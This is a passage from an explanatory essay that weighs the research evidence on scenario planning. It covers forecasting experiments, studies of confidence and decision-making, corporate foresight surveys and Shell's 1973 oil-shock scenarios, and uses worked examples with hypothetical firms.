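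Scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training (p < .001), and probability training improved it more (p = .026, meaning that if the two modules were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 2.6% of the time). Because people chose which questions to answer, the researchers adjusted for how hard each question was. The unadjusted averages, for questions that stayed open at least a month, vary more:

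| How they worked | When they forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone | Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone | Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Seeing others' forecasts | First week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Seeing others' forecasts | Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Seeing others' forecasts | Last week | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
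| In teams | First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams | Middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| In teams | Last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

People with scenario training did better than those with no training in six of the nine rows, equally well in two, and slightly worse in one. Probability training helped in all nine. A simple average of the rows gives 0.36 for no training, 0.34 for scenario training and 0.31 for probability training. On yes-or-no questions, those scores correspond to assigning probabilities of about 58%, 59% and 60% to the outcome that occurs. Scenario training produced only a small gain, but it also took little effort.

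Some events surprised everybody. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed quietly. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so the death doesn't make 20% a bad forecast, but a planner who prepared only for the likely outcome would have been unprepared for what happened.

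The experiment is good evidence about a short course in scenario thinking but much weaker evidence about scenario planning. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, whereas Northmoor's managers need to think ten years ahead. The volunteers also took the course at a computer, while a management team may spend months building its own scenarios.

The results also can't show which part of the course helped. The scenario module included warnings against overpredicting change and against giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. These are rules of probability, and they may account for the whole improvement. In the second year, the researchers moved the people with scenario training into other groups and did not repeat the comparison. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes their later module,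 which taught people to imagine possible futures alongside the probability rules. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the training, but tests of a combined module can't isolate the effect of imagining futures.

### When every future seems more likely

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on the tournament, had earlier found that scenarios could make experts less accurate. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports almost twenty years of forecasts by political experts. The experts he called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily, usually forecast better than the "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory.

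Tetlock then put some of the experts through scenario exercises on the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Collins describes the Canadian exercise in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. It took place around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. When Tetlock asked whether the country would break up, the experts' probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. He then split the possible futures into many more specific ones, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness between the two sides. When the experts gave a probability to each, the total averaged 158%, and 209% among foxes.

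For example, suppose an expert first gives a country a 30% chance of breaking up and a 70% chance of staying together. She then considers four ways it could break up. Each makes a believable story, so she gives each 20%, for a total of 80%. She also considers three ways it could stay together and gives each 25%, for a total of 75%. None of these numbers looks unreasonable alone, but they add up to 155%. Tetlock writes that it becomes "increasingly taxing" to keep the other possibilities in focus. This error is closely related to the conjunction fallacy.

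Even after the expert scales down all her probabilities in proportion so that they add up to 100%, she gives break-up a 52% chance, compared with her original 30%. Canada stayed together, so her Brier score worsens from 0.18 to 0.53. Collins reports that after the real experts made this kind of correction, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

The economist Bryan Caplan adds in *Mind Wide Open*, a 2006 post on the economics site Econlib, that the exercise misled foxes most when they specialised in the topic. This makes sense because an open-minded specialist can think of a plausible route to almost any outcome, including the odd ones that hedgehogs dismissed.

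This result depends partly on the topics, because the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. If Canada had broken up, the invented expert's score would have improved from 0.98 to 0.47, and a similar exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988 might have made real experts more accurate. Two topics are too few to show whether such exercises generally improve or reduce accuracy. Probabilities that total 158% are an error whatever happens, because they should total 100%.

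Users of intuitive logics write a few stories and don't ask for a probability for each branch of a tree. But a manager who has just read four convincing stories will probably still form some sense of how likely each one is, and no one will have checked whether those probabilities add up to more than 100%. The tournament's scenario training warned people about this mistake before they made any forecasts, which may be why it helped a little, whereas Tetlock's exercise did harm.

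### Do scenarios make people less sure?

The two early experiments on confidence seem to contradict each other. Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast business issues they had chosen themselves, such as profit margin or market share, and to give a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, indicating less confidence. In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 students read one scenario, two or none, then made forecasts covering the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make students less confident than reading one.

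*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests two reasons for the difference. First, Schoemaker had no control group, unlike Kuhn and Sniezek, so his students might have widened their ranges just because they were asked twice. Second, his students knew their subjects, while Kuhn and Sniezek's psychology undergraduates had to predict things like world population and the murder rate in Chicago. People who know little about a subject may well feel better informed after reading a page about it.

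The results may not conflict. Schoemaker measured how wide a range of outcomes his students thought possible. Kuhn and Sniezek's main finding is about how sure people felt that their forecasts were right. They treat this confidence as separate from uncertainty about the outcome, which changed with the number and type of scenarios. A person can learn that murder rates depend on many things, give a wider range, and trust the new range more than the old one.

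We can't tell whether such a change is an improvement until the outcome is known, and for students who made fifty-year forecasts in the 1990s, that won't be until the 2040s. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, avoided the wait by using artificial data. They showed 68 business students graphs of weekly demand for six products and asked them to forecast the next week's demand. Demand for every product varied randomly around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. Some students saw only the graphs. Others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic story about each product, in either a mild or a strong version.

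Students without stories missed the correct figure by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those with mild stories and 23.4 for those with strong ones. A standard forecasting program missed by 10.7. The researchers think that the students believed whichever story matched the latest week's sales. If sales had just jumped to 150 by chance, for example, the optimistic story would supply a reason for the jump, and the student would forecast continued high sales.

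The stories didn't eliminate overconfidence either. Each student estimated the probability that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast. Even for a student who forecast exactly 125, the correct probability was about 38% for the steadier products and 20% for the more erratic ones. On average, the students' answers implied far too little variation in demand, with or without stories.

This was a hard test for scenarios because the stories contained no useful information, so responding to them could only make forecasts worse. Real scenarios about a new competitor or a change in the law may give managers information that past sales don't. But Goodwin and colleagues also cite a 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol in which optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios made people more confident without making them more accurate. They report that *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*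 (Önkal, Sayim and Gönül, 2013) found a similar rise in confidence. Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change in confidence among the transport experts they studied.

The best evidence for the planners' view comes from the tournament, where forecasters tended to be overconfident, but less so if they had been trained. Probability training also had this effect without using any stories, so the tournament gives little support to the idea that contrasting stories in particular make people humbler.

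### "Scenarios are not predictions"

Scenario planners often say that their scenarios are meant to challenge assumptions and help people adapt, not to be accurate, and so shouldn't be judged right or wrong. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) summarise this view fairly in *A Better Crystal Ball*, although Tetlock has spent decades scoring forecasts.

Giving Northmoor's four stories a Brier score would be silly, since the managers never claimed that any of them would come true. Forecasters also have little to offer that far ahead. Scoblic and Tetlock say that even the best forecasters' predictions become hard to distinguish from random guessing three to five years out.

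The reply works less well for the beliefs people take away from the exercise, because people act on those beliefs. Suppose Southmere's managers think fast growth has a 10% chance, then read a vivid account of it and come to think the chance is more like 25%. That change is enough to switch them from plan A, the small treatment works, to plan C, the expandable one. Judging whether the story helped requires asking how likely fast growth was. If 25% is about right, the switch saves them £6.5 million on average. If 10% was right all along, it costs them £2.2 million.

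Overconfidence is a kind of inaccuracy, so planners who claim that scenarios reduce it have to let researchers measure accuracy. They could instead claim only that scenarios lead people to choose more flexible plans, which researchers can test separately. Anyone who uses signposts is also forecasting, because they have to judge which scenario is unfolding.

### Scoring the signposts

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with forecasting. Scenario writers describe several distant futures, then work out what early signs of each would appear in the next year or two. They turn these signs into questions precise enough for a clairvoyant to answer without asking what the words mean, such as "Will China control the island of Itu Aba on 31 December 2020?" rather than "Will China threaten American interests?" Forecasters then give each question a probability and keep updating it.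 Because a group of varied questions bears on each scenario, no single event should sway the planners too much.

Suppose Northmoor's managers give fast growth in data centres a 25% chance. They ask forecasters whether the government will approve the region's first very large data centre by the end of next year. They think approval has a 60% chance if growth is going to be fast and a 20% chance if it is going to be slow, which makes 30% overall. Under Bayes' rule, approval would raise the chance of fast growth to

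$$\frac{0.25\times0.6}{0.25\times0.6+0.75\times0.2}=50\%$$

and a refusal would lower it to about 14%. The managers needn't wait for either. If forecasters hear something that raises the chance of approval from 30% to 45%, the chance of fast growth goes up to about 30% straight away. Ordinary signposts, including Northmoor's own triggers, react only after something has happened.

The 60% and the 20% are the weak point, because forecasters can build a long record on questions about next year, but nobody will know for ten years whether approval was a good sign of fast growth. If the true figures were 35% and 30%, approval would raise the chance of fast growth only from 25% to 28%. One question on Scoblic and Tetlock's list for a "Triumphant China" in 2050 is whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Almost nobody expected that, so forecasters could learn very little from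 the answer (official growth was about 5%).

Even good forecasting questions can mislead planners. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) illustrated the proposal with two futures for COVID-19, a quick return to normal life and a disruption lasting months or years. The signpost for telling them apart was whether an effective vaccine could be distributed by the following spring. Many countries were vaccinating people by then, but the Delta and Omicron waves followed within the year. A forecaster could have been right about the vaccine and still led planners to prepare for the wrong future. Axios also warned that people are bad at recognising important events as they happen, and noted that journalists ignored the 2012 paper on the gene-editing method CRISPR.

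*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, set out three scenarios for 2025 that differed in how tense relations between the United States and China became and how well the AI industry did. The researchers broke each scenario into trends, found statistics for each trend, and asked a crowd to forecast them. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered. To measure the crowd's departure from trend, the researchers divided the gap between its forecast and a projection of past data by the width of the projection's confidence interval. The crowd expected trade between the two countries to be $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure from trend was 0.9.

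Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely. They relied partly on judgement because they thought it too early to combine the trends into one score per scenario. One trend would have dominated a simple average of each scenario's trends. In the first year of the pandemic, the crowd expected so many remote jobs for software engineers that this trend scored 5.2, while no other trend moved by more than 0.6. The average would therefore have put the remaining scenario, a friendly world of remote work, first at 0.86, ahead of "Tense Economic-Security Balance" (rising tension and an AI boom) at 0.33 and "Domestic & Securitized" (rising tension and a decline in AI) at −0.86.

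The brief presented the method as a proof of concept and gave no results on accuracy, but some outcomes are now known. American trade in goods with China came to roughly $655 billion in 2021, close to the projection and about $150 billion more than the crowd expected. Yet tension rose and the AI industry boomed, much as in "Tense Economic-Security Balance", the scenario that the crowd's forecasts of AI investment had slightly favoured. The crowd had therefore pointed towards roughly the right future but badly misjudged trade, one of the main signs of it.

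## Experiments on the choices people make

A scenario exercise may help a manager choose a better plan even if it doesn't improve the manager's forecasts. Researchers can test this by giving people the same decision, showing some of them scenarios and others a forecast, and comparing their choices.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on a decision about managing a fishery. Participants had to recommend a strategy that met several objectives under great uncertainty. They all used a tool that encouraged them to explore many options, which showed scenarios to some and forecasts to the others. The two groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently in large part because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

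This experiment gives no sign that scenario planning leads people to consider more options, although scenario planners often hope it will. But the tool prompted both groups to look widely, which may have hidden a difference between them.

### Is the robust choice the better one?

Gong and colleagues counted a strategy as robust if it performed well over the full range of uncertainties. Lempert's own method has much the same aim. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes robust strategies as ones that "perform well over a wide range of futures". The experiment therefore shows that scenarios lead people towards the kind of choice that advocates of scenarios recommend, but it does not show that those people chose better.

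A robust plan can cost more on average than a less cautious one when the bad future is unlikely, as with Southmere Water's expandable treatment works. Whether the scenario group chose better therefore depends on how likely the worst cases were and how much harm they would do.

If the worst-case explanation is right and people who see a forecast neglect bad outcomes, simply adding a bad outcome to the forecast might be enough. An experiment could test whether the rest of the scenario work adds anything by including a third group that sees a forecast and one clearly described worst case.

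### Experts who keep their options open

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies invited heads of freight companies, transport executives, government planners and other experts, and told them that their evaluations would inform the planning.

Before two of the workshops, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were. The researchers randomly assigned the experts to one of several scenarios, with a similar mix of professions in each group. Each group read its scenario, watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need. The experts then divided 100 points among the investments, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and showed their votes with poker chips. The groups then compared results and looked for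 investments that were useful in most futures and wasteful in none. The experts answered the original questions again after working with one scenario, and once more after seeing them all.

Experts at a state transport department changed 189 of 343 judgements (55%) between the first questionnaire and the last, and experts at an ocean port changed 198 of 285 (69.5%). Overall confidence hardly changed. The department's experts were "highly certain" of 158 judgements before the workshop and 157 after it, and average confidence at the port went from 0.811 to 0.814, where 1 means certainty.

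The share of changed judgements is hard to interpret because the researchers counted even small changes in confidence and had no control group. The agencies wanted everyone's advice, so nobody could sit out. People who answer the same question twice within a week often give slightly different answers for no particular reason. The port's experts also used a finer confidence scale, which gave them more ways to differ from their first answer.

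The department's experts supported the investment in 80% of their judgements before the workshop and 73% after it. Random changes would mostly cancel out, so something during the day probably made the experts more selective, though a day of discussion without scenarios might have done the same.

Phadnis and colleagues also found that experts' judgements tended to change in line with their group's scenario. At the port, when a group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements about it became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When a group had voted an investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. However, the same experts cast the votes and filled in the questionnaires. An expert persuaded by colleagues to support a new railway would probably vote for it and rate it more highly afterwards, even without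 a scenario.

The third workshop, at a federal transport agency, comes closest to testing whether scenarios lead people to choose flexible plans. Its 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. This gave 351 pairs of answers:

| Option | Before the workshop | After seeing all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible: carry out specific projects) | 65.2% | 50.1% |
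| 2 | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 23.1% |
| 4 (most flexible: allocate money to that type of infrastructure) | 7.4% | 11.4% |

The least flexible option lost 53 answers, or about two per expert, and most of these went to option 3. Phadnis and colleagues report p < 0.001 for both of those changes, using a test that treats every answer as independent. But four experts who abandoned option 1 for all 13 types would account for almost the whole drop. If each person gives $m$ answers, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ answers carry roughly as much information as

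$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, the 351 answers are worth about 103, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the drop in option 1. The shift may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figure implies.

The cause of the shift is also unclear. The questionnaire stated how flexible each option was, and the experts had just spent a day discussing how uncertain the future is, so some may have given the answer that seemed expected. Flexibility also has a drawback, because an agency that sets money aside for ports has not yet built one. Half the answers still favoured specific projects at the end of the day, and Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought America's worn-out infrastructure needed work in any future.

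### Giving up a strategy that used to work

People often keep using a strategy after conditions change and it no longer works well. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) describes how Audia, Locke and Smith studied this first in company records and then in an experiment. They gave two groups the same task, but showed one group figures for good past performance and the other figures for poor past performance. Past success made people less likely to see that they needed a new strategy.

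Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, tested whether scenarios make people less likely to stick with an old strategy. Participants played a business game over several rounds and had to change strategy to succeed. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in new strategies, and so more likely to switch to the winning one.

This is better evidence than a preference for flexibility because the game had a right answer, but that answer was always to switch. Any exercise that made players more inclined to switch would have helped them, even if it taught them nothing about when to do so. Suppose scenario work makes managers 20 percentage points more likely to switch whether or not they need to. If a necessary switch gains £10 million and an unnecessary one costs £5 million, the exercise pays only when more than a third of the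 companies using it need to switch. Researchers could test for this by adding a version of the game in which the old strategy remained the best. If scenario users kept the old strategy in that version and switched in the other, scenarios would be improving their judgement as well as their willingness to switch.

The exercise was less effective for players who had done very well with the old strategy. This may be partly reasonable, since a long run of success is evidence for a strategy, and a sensible player would want stronger evidence before dropping it. It is still a problem for the method, because successful organisations are the most prone to keeping an old strategy too long. The leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center had decades of dominance behind them when they rejected a future of commercial spaceflight.

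Phadnis and colleagues similarly found that, after working with one scenario, experts changed only about 36% of the judgements they had been surest of, compared with roughly three-quarters of the rest. Part of this gap comes from the scale, however. An expert who has already given the most confident answer can't become any surer, so that answer can change in only one direction.

### Choices that depend on wording

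Researchers can also detect one kind of flaw in a decision without knowing the future. Suppose a restructuring plan affects 600 jobs. A manager contradicts herself if she approves the plan when told it will save 200 of those jobs but rejects it when told it will lose 400. Psychologists call this framing bias.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias. The students were randomly assigned to a full scenario process, a partial one or a control group, which gave a firmer basis for comparison than the transport workshops had. Someone who has just pictured a decision turning out well and badly may find it easier to see that, when 600 jobs are at risk, saving 200 and losing 400 are the same result. Consistency is only a minimum standard, however, because a manager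 at Southmere Water who always builds the small treatment works, however a colleague describes it, is free of framing bias but may still run out of water.

Meissner and Wulf also report that scenario planning improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who put effort into an elaborate process may rate their decision highly because of that effort.

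### Which futures people see

All of these effects depend on the scenarios, and researchers have compared ways of producing them. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) studied scenario discovery, the step in Robust Decision Making where analysts look for a short description of the futures in which a plan fails.

The usual descriptions set a separate limit on each factor, which can fit the failures badly. Suppose population growth and growth in water use per person can each be anywhere from 0% to 5% a year, and the simulation samples all combinations equally often. A plan fails when the two add up to more than 7%. The description "both above 3%" includes 78% of the failures, but 12.5% of the futures it includes are not failures. An analyst can describe the failures exactly by adding the two factors together and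 setting a single limit, "total demand growth above 7%". Parker and colleagues call this rotating the inputs.

In two experiments, people preferred the simpler and more accurate descriptions produced by combining factors, but mainly when the factors were similar in kind. For example, population and water use per person combine into total water demand, which managers already think about. A weighted sum of rainfall and interest rates might fit the failures just as well, but few managers would know how to use it. In interviews, experts found ordinary written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the computed scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing between options. These opinions don't show whether people would make better choices using the computed scenarios.

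The wording of the instructions can also change how extreme the futures are. In the standard version of intuitive logics, a group gives each uncertainty two outcomes that are extreme but still "plausible". Advocates say this stretches people's thinking further than asking what is probable. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this claim online with 264 graduates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants studied diagrams of the forces that might drive COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK, then gave a high and a low value for both measures, six months to a year ahead of the latest figure. The researchers asked one group for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" ones.

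For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 in the "probable" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £193,000 in the "surprising" group. For monthly deaths, the average gaps were about 5,100, 7,400 and 25,000. A few enormous guesses probably explain much of the 25,000 figure, and about four-fifths of it comes from people who saw a simple diagram of the causes. Among those who saw a complicated diagram, the "surprising" group gave a slightly narrower range than the "plausible" group.

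People naturally give more extreme numbers when asked for surprising ones. The similarity between the numbers they give as "plausible" and "probable" is more of a problem for scenario planners. The small difference between the two was statistically significant for house prices but not for deaths. If managers take the words to mean much the same thing, they may test their plans only against futures close to the present, and a plan that looks robust may fail just outside that range.

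Participants in the experiment only gave estimates and did not have to choose a plan. A wider range could change a choice, as the early drought did for Southmere under the minimax regret rule, but it could also lead managers to spend money on futures too unlikely to matter. The typical UK house price in August 2022 was about £296,000. This was within the average "probable" range of about £232,000 to £307,000, so the extra width was unnecessary in this case.

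### What a laboratory can show

Some scholars doubt that we can learn much about planning from experiments. In 1977 the management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued that a simplified laboratory task "eliminates the very characteristics that determine the organization's responses". A real scenario exercise may last for months and, unlike a business game played by students, may involve people who have rivals and must protect their careers and budgets.

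In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire and colleagues accept much of this description but not the conclusion. They compare scenario planning to treating an illness that has both biological and social causes. Doctors may expect a drug and social support to work best together, but they still test each separately before testing the combination. Similarly, an experiment can isolate one part of a scenario exercise, while case studies trace the whole process. Their model is the research on past success, in which Audia and colleagues found the pattern in real companies before testing one cause of it in the laboratory.

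Derbyshire and colleagues think no experiment on scenario planning has used both random sampling and random assignment. Random sampling selects the participants, so that the results apply to a wider population, and random assignment decides which of them get the scenarios, so that the two groups are comparable. Meissner and Wulf used random assignment, but their participants were students, who may differ from senior managers, and the exercise left out many of the connected problems that managers face. Splitting one company's executives into two groups would be difficult because those who did the exercise would talk to those who did not.

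Schoemaker's theory that convincing stories counteract overconfidence has done badly when tested with different people and methods. Phadnis and colleagues did not find the effect, and neither did Derbyshire and colleagues in a separate experiment. But Derbyshire and colleagues also argue that a change of setting can explain a different result. Researchers who use that explanation too freely could count every success in favour of scenario planning and blame every failure on the setting. To avoid this, they would need to say beforehand where they expect the effect to appear.

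Derbyshire and colleagues propose experiments on managers doing a scenario exercise in a real company, repeated across several companies. They would measure the effect on each manager, because they think a firm's strategy is unlikely to change unless its people first change their minds. This is reasonable for a study of beliefs but less so for a study of decisions, because ten managers may each come to favour a flexible plan and still approve the old one if none of them wants to oppose the chief executive. Managers in the same firm also influence one another. If their answers have a correlation of 0.3 within each firm, 200 managers from 20 firms provide about as much information as 54 independent people.

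The timing of the measurement also matters. The transport experts gave their final answers on the day of the workshop and were not accountable for what they recommended. Phadnis and colleagues don't know how long the effect lasts, and suggest that regular use of scenarios, as at Shell, might work differently from a one-day workshop. In the NASA case, a questionnaire at the 2006 retreat would have recorded a failure, since the leaders rejected the team's scenarios. But according to Chermack and colleagues, the centre later formed strategic alliances, created the post of chief technologist and began using the language of scenarios in its everyday work.

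To look for slow effects, researchers could randomly choose which companies run a scenario exercise this year and which wait two years, then compare the investments each group approves in the meantime. This design would avoid the need to divide managers within one company. However, the waiting companies would have to hold off on their own scenario work, and detecting a modest effect might take many more than 20 firms.

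## Results in organisations that plan with scenarios

Without a trial of that kind, researchers have to compare companies that chose to look ahead with companies that did not. *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) reports the most ambitious comparison. In autumn 2008, 467 large European firms were invited to complete a questionnaire about how they spotted and responded to changes in their markets. 135 replied, and 83 gave complete and consistent answers. Rohrbeck and Kum then looked up how the firms were doing in 2015.

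They compared each firm's foresight work with how much it needed, because a firm in a quiet market needs less. Ten questions measured need, which depended on how complicated the firm's surroundings were and how fast they changed. Another 35 measured maturity, or how well the firm noticed change, worked out what it meant and tried out responses. The researchers turned each average score, on a scale of 1 to 5, into a level from 1 to 4. A firm's need was the higher of its levels for complexity and speed of change, and its maturity was the lowest of its levels for the three abilities. If need and maturity matched, the firm was "vigilant". A firm one level short was "vulnerable", one that fell further short was "in danger", and one with more foresight than it needed was "neurotic".

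Small differences can move a firm between these groups. Suppose Northmoor Grid has a need of 3 and reaches level 3 for noticing change and for interpreting it, but its scores on the 12 questions about trying out responses add up to 35. The average is 2.92, which puts it at level 2, so it is classed as vulnerable. If its manager had marked one answer one point higher, the average would be 3 and Northmoor would be classed as vigilant.

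### Do prepared firms earn more?

In 2015, vigilant firms had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 12% overall. This is the source of the claim that they were 33% more profitable. Their market value had grown by 75% since 2008, compared with 25% overall, which Rohrbeck and Kum describe as 200% additional growth. The profit figures cover 70 firms, but the market value figures cover only the 42 listed on a stock exchange.

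Rohrbeck and Kum mention that one firm made up 5% of the vigilant group, so about 20 of the 70 firms were vigilant, and perhaps a dozen of the 42. With so few, a single success can raise the average a lot. For example, twelve firms would average 75% growth if eleven grew by 30% and one grew by 570%.

A comparison within industries is more convincing. Vigilant firms made up 63% of those in the top fifth of their industry for profitability, but only 24% of those in the bottom fifth. Rohrbeck and Kum count any difference above 15% as significant, which is not a statistical test. But their description of ten vigilant firms in the top group implies that it had 16 members. If the bottom group had 17, four of them vigilant, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.04. The link is probably not just luck, though the evidence is modest.

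Rohrbeck and Kum compared firms' preparedness with their profits in 2008 to check whether successful firms simply had more money to spend on foresight. The best performers were less prepared than the worst, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. Over the next seven years, 40% of vigilant firms moved up a performance group, compared with 9% of the others. Some of that difference could be recovery from a low starting point, because a financial crisis was under way in 2008 and firms tend to recover somewhat after an unusually bad year, whatever they do.

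Recovery would not normally take firms above the average, unless they were good companies having a bad year. Good management could also explain the result, since it may produce both a competent foresight team and rising profits.

The data have other weaknesses. One manager answered for each firm, often one who worked in innovation or foresight and might have wanted that work to look good. The profit figures came from a separate database, so the manager could not inflate them. Thirteen of the 83 firms had no usable profit data for 2015. If some of them had gone bankrupt or been bought, the averages describe only the survivors. That would understate any benefit of foresight if the missing firms were mostly unprepared, and exaggerate it if they were mostly vigilant.

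Even if foresight did raise profits, the study would provide little evidence about scenarios, because none of its questions about foresight practices mentions them. The successful firms had teams looking for new technologies, groups of customers to consult and units that worked with start-ups. A firm in a calm market could also count as vigilant while doing very little foresight. The neurotic firms, which did more foresight than they needed, were the only group to lose market value on average, with a fall of 6%.

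*Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia* describes a company whose top managers may have looked too far ahead. The researchers spent 18 months at one site of a British defence-services firm, which they call Defenserve, with about 1,200 employees. Its top managers used scenarios extensively and had clear views of futures from five to 50 years away, but they took little interest in daily operations and could not get the staff to commit to their plans. Long government contracts had hidden these problems for 30 years, until a new government began cutting defence spending in 2010. The researchers do not claim that scenarios caused the managers' long-sightedness, and people whose job was to win 15-year contracts might well have had it anyway.

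An older study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) measured scenario planning itself and found that its use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. But as Phadnis points out, stronger firms may be more likely to use scenarios. The result for water is particularly hard to interpret because a regulator limits what most of the companies can charge, so their profits depend heavily on its decisions. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 sources, identified no other study that measured the effect of scenarios on an organisation's performance.

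### Before and after the workshops

Thomas Chermack of Colorado State University and several groups of colleagues have studied whether scenario planning changes the people who take part. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) asked 170 people from ten organisations how they make decisions, before and after a scenario project. On a five-point scale, their average score for intuitive decision-making rose from 2.91 to 4.02, while the average for rational decision-making fell from 3.78 to 2.71. They also reported relying more on other people's advice and being less inclined to put decisions off or make them on impulse. Among 44 people who did no scenario work, the only clear change was that they became more inclined to put decisions off.

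Bodin and colleagues welcome the shift as a move towards more creative decision-making. But the questions on rational decision-making are about double-checking information and thinking carefully before deciding. If participants really did much less of this after a few workshops, that should worry their employers. More likely, they had learned which answers the facilitators would approve of.

The comparison group does not rule this out, because its members had attended no workshops and had no facilitators to please. The group also differed from the participants at the start. For example, 41% of its members had been with their organisation for more than ten years, compared with 13% of the participants who gave their details.

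Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, tested whether scenarios help an organisation respond quickly to change. They ran projects lasting about four months in four organisations and asked 42 participants to rate their organisation's agility before and after. The survey covered how well the organisation set strategy, noticed changes, tested ideas and put them into practice. The average rating in each of these four areas changed by no more than 0.11 points on a scale of 0 to 6.

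The sample was slightly smaller than planned, but this was not the main reason the researchers found no effect. Their confidence intervals rule out average changes of more than about a third of a point, so the projects probably did not make much difference to these ratings. The ratings can't show whether the organisations later became more agile, because participants gave their second ratings at the end of the last workshop, before anyone had had time to act on the scenarios. Participants who had just learned how slowly their company reacts might also have rated it lower, even if the workshops had made it a little faster.

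The two studies used similar workshops. In one, people described themselves very differently afterwards, while in the other they saw their organisations much as before. This difference would make sense if scenario work changes how people talk about decisions more than it changes what their employer can do, but the researchers did not observe a decision in either study.

### Shell and the oil shock

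Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil-shortage scenarios that Wack's team wrote at Shell. Between October 1973 and January 1974, the price of crude oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. Chermack and colleagues repeat the usual account that the scenarios enabled Shell to react quickly and successfully. Supporters add that Shell slowed its investment in refineries sooner than its competitors and later became one of the strongest large oil companies.

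Shell had the scenarios before the crisis, which makes this better evidence than an account put together afterwards, but it is much less clear that they caused its success. Wack himself wrote in 1985 that no more than about a third of Shell's most important decision centres had really been acting on them. Shell also owned less crude oil than its refineries needed and bought the rest. It therefore had less to lose when producing countries took over their oilfields during the 1970s than BP, which produced more than it could refine. Shell's national companies had considerable freedom to run their own affairs, which may have helped them adjust regardless of what the planners in London had written.

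It is also debatable how much of this success was due to scenarios rather than forecasts. Wack believed that trouble over oil supplies was close to inevitable. His team told managers that the comfortable future most of them expected would need several miracles at once. This amounts to a forecast presented in a way that made it hard to dismiss. Other people were making similar forecasts without scenarios. In April 1973 James Akins, an energy official at the US State Department, warned of a coming oil crisis in *Foreign Affairs*. A company that took Akins seriously could have made much the same preparations as Shell.

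Scenarios may have persuaded some of Shell's managers to act on a forecast they would otherwise have ignored. That would be a benefit, but it would not show that planners can do without forecasts.

Shell continued to write scenarios after 1973. In 1995 it planned to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil-storage buoy, in the Atlantic, but dropped the plan after protests and a consumer boycott that it had not expected. Neither this mistake nor the 1973 case proves whether scenarios work, but people who teach scenario planning tell the story of 1973 far more often.

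### A failure and a success

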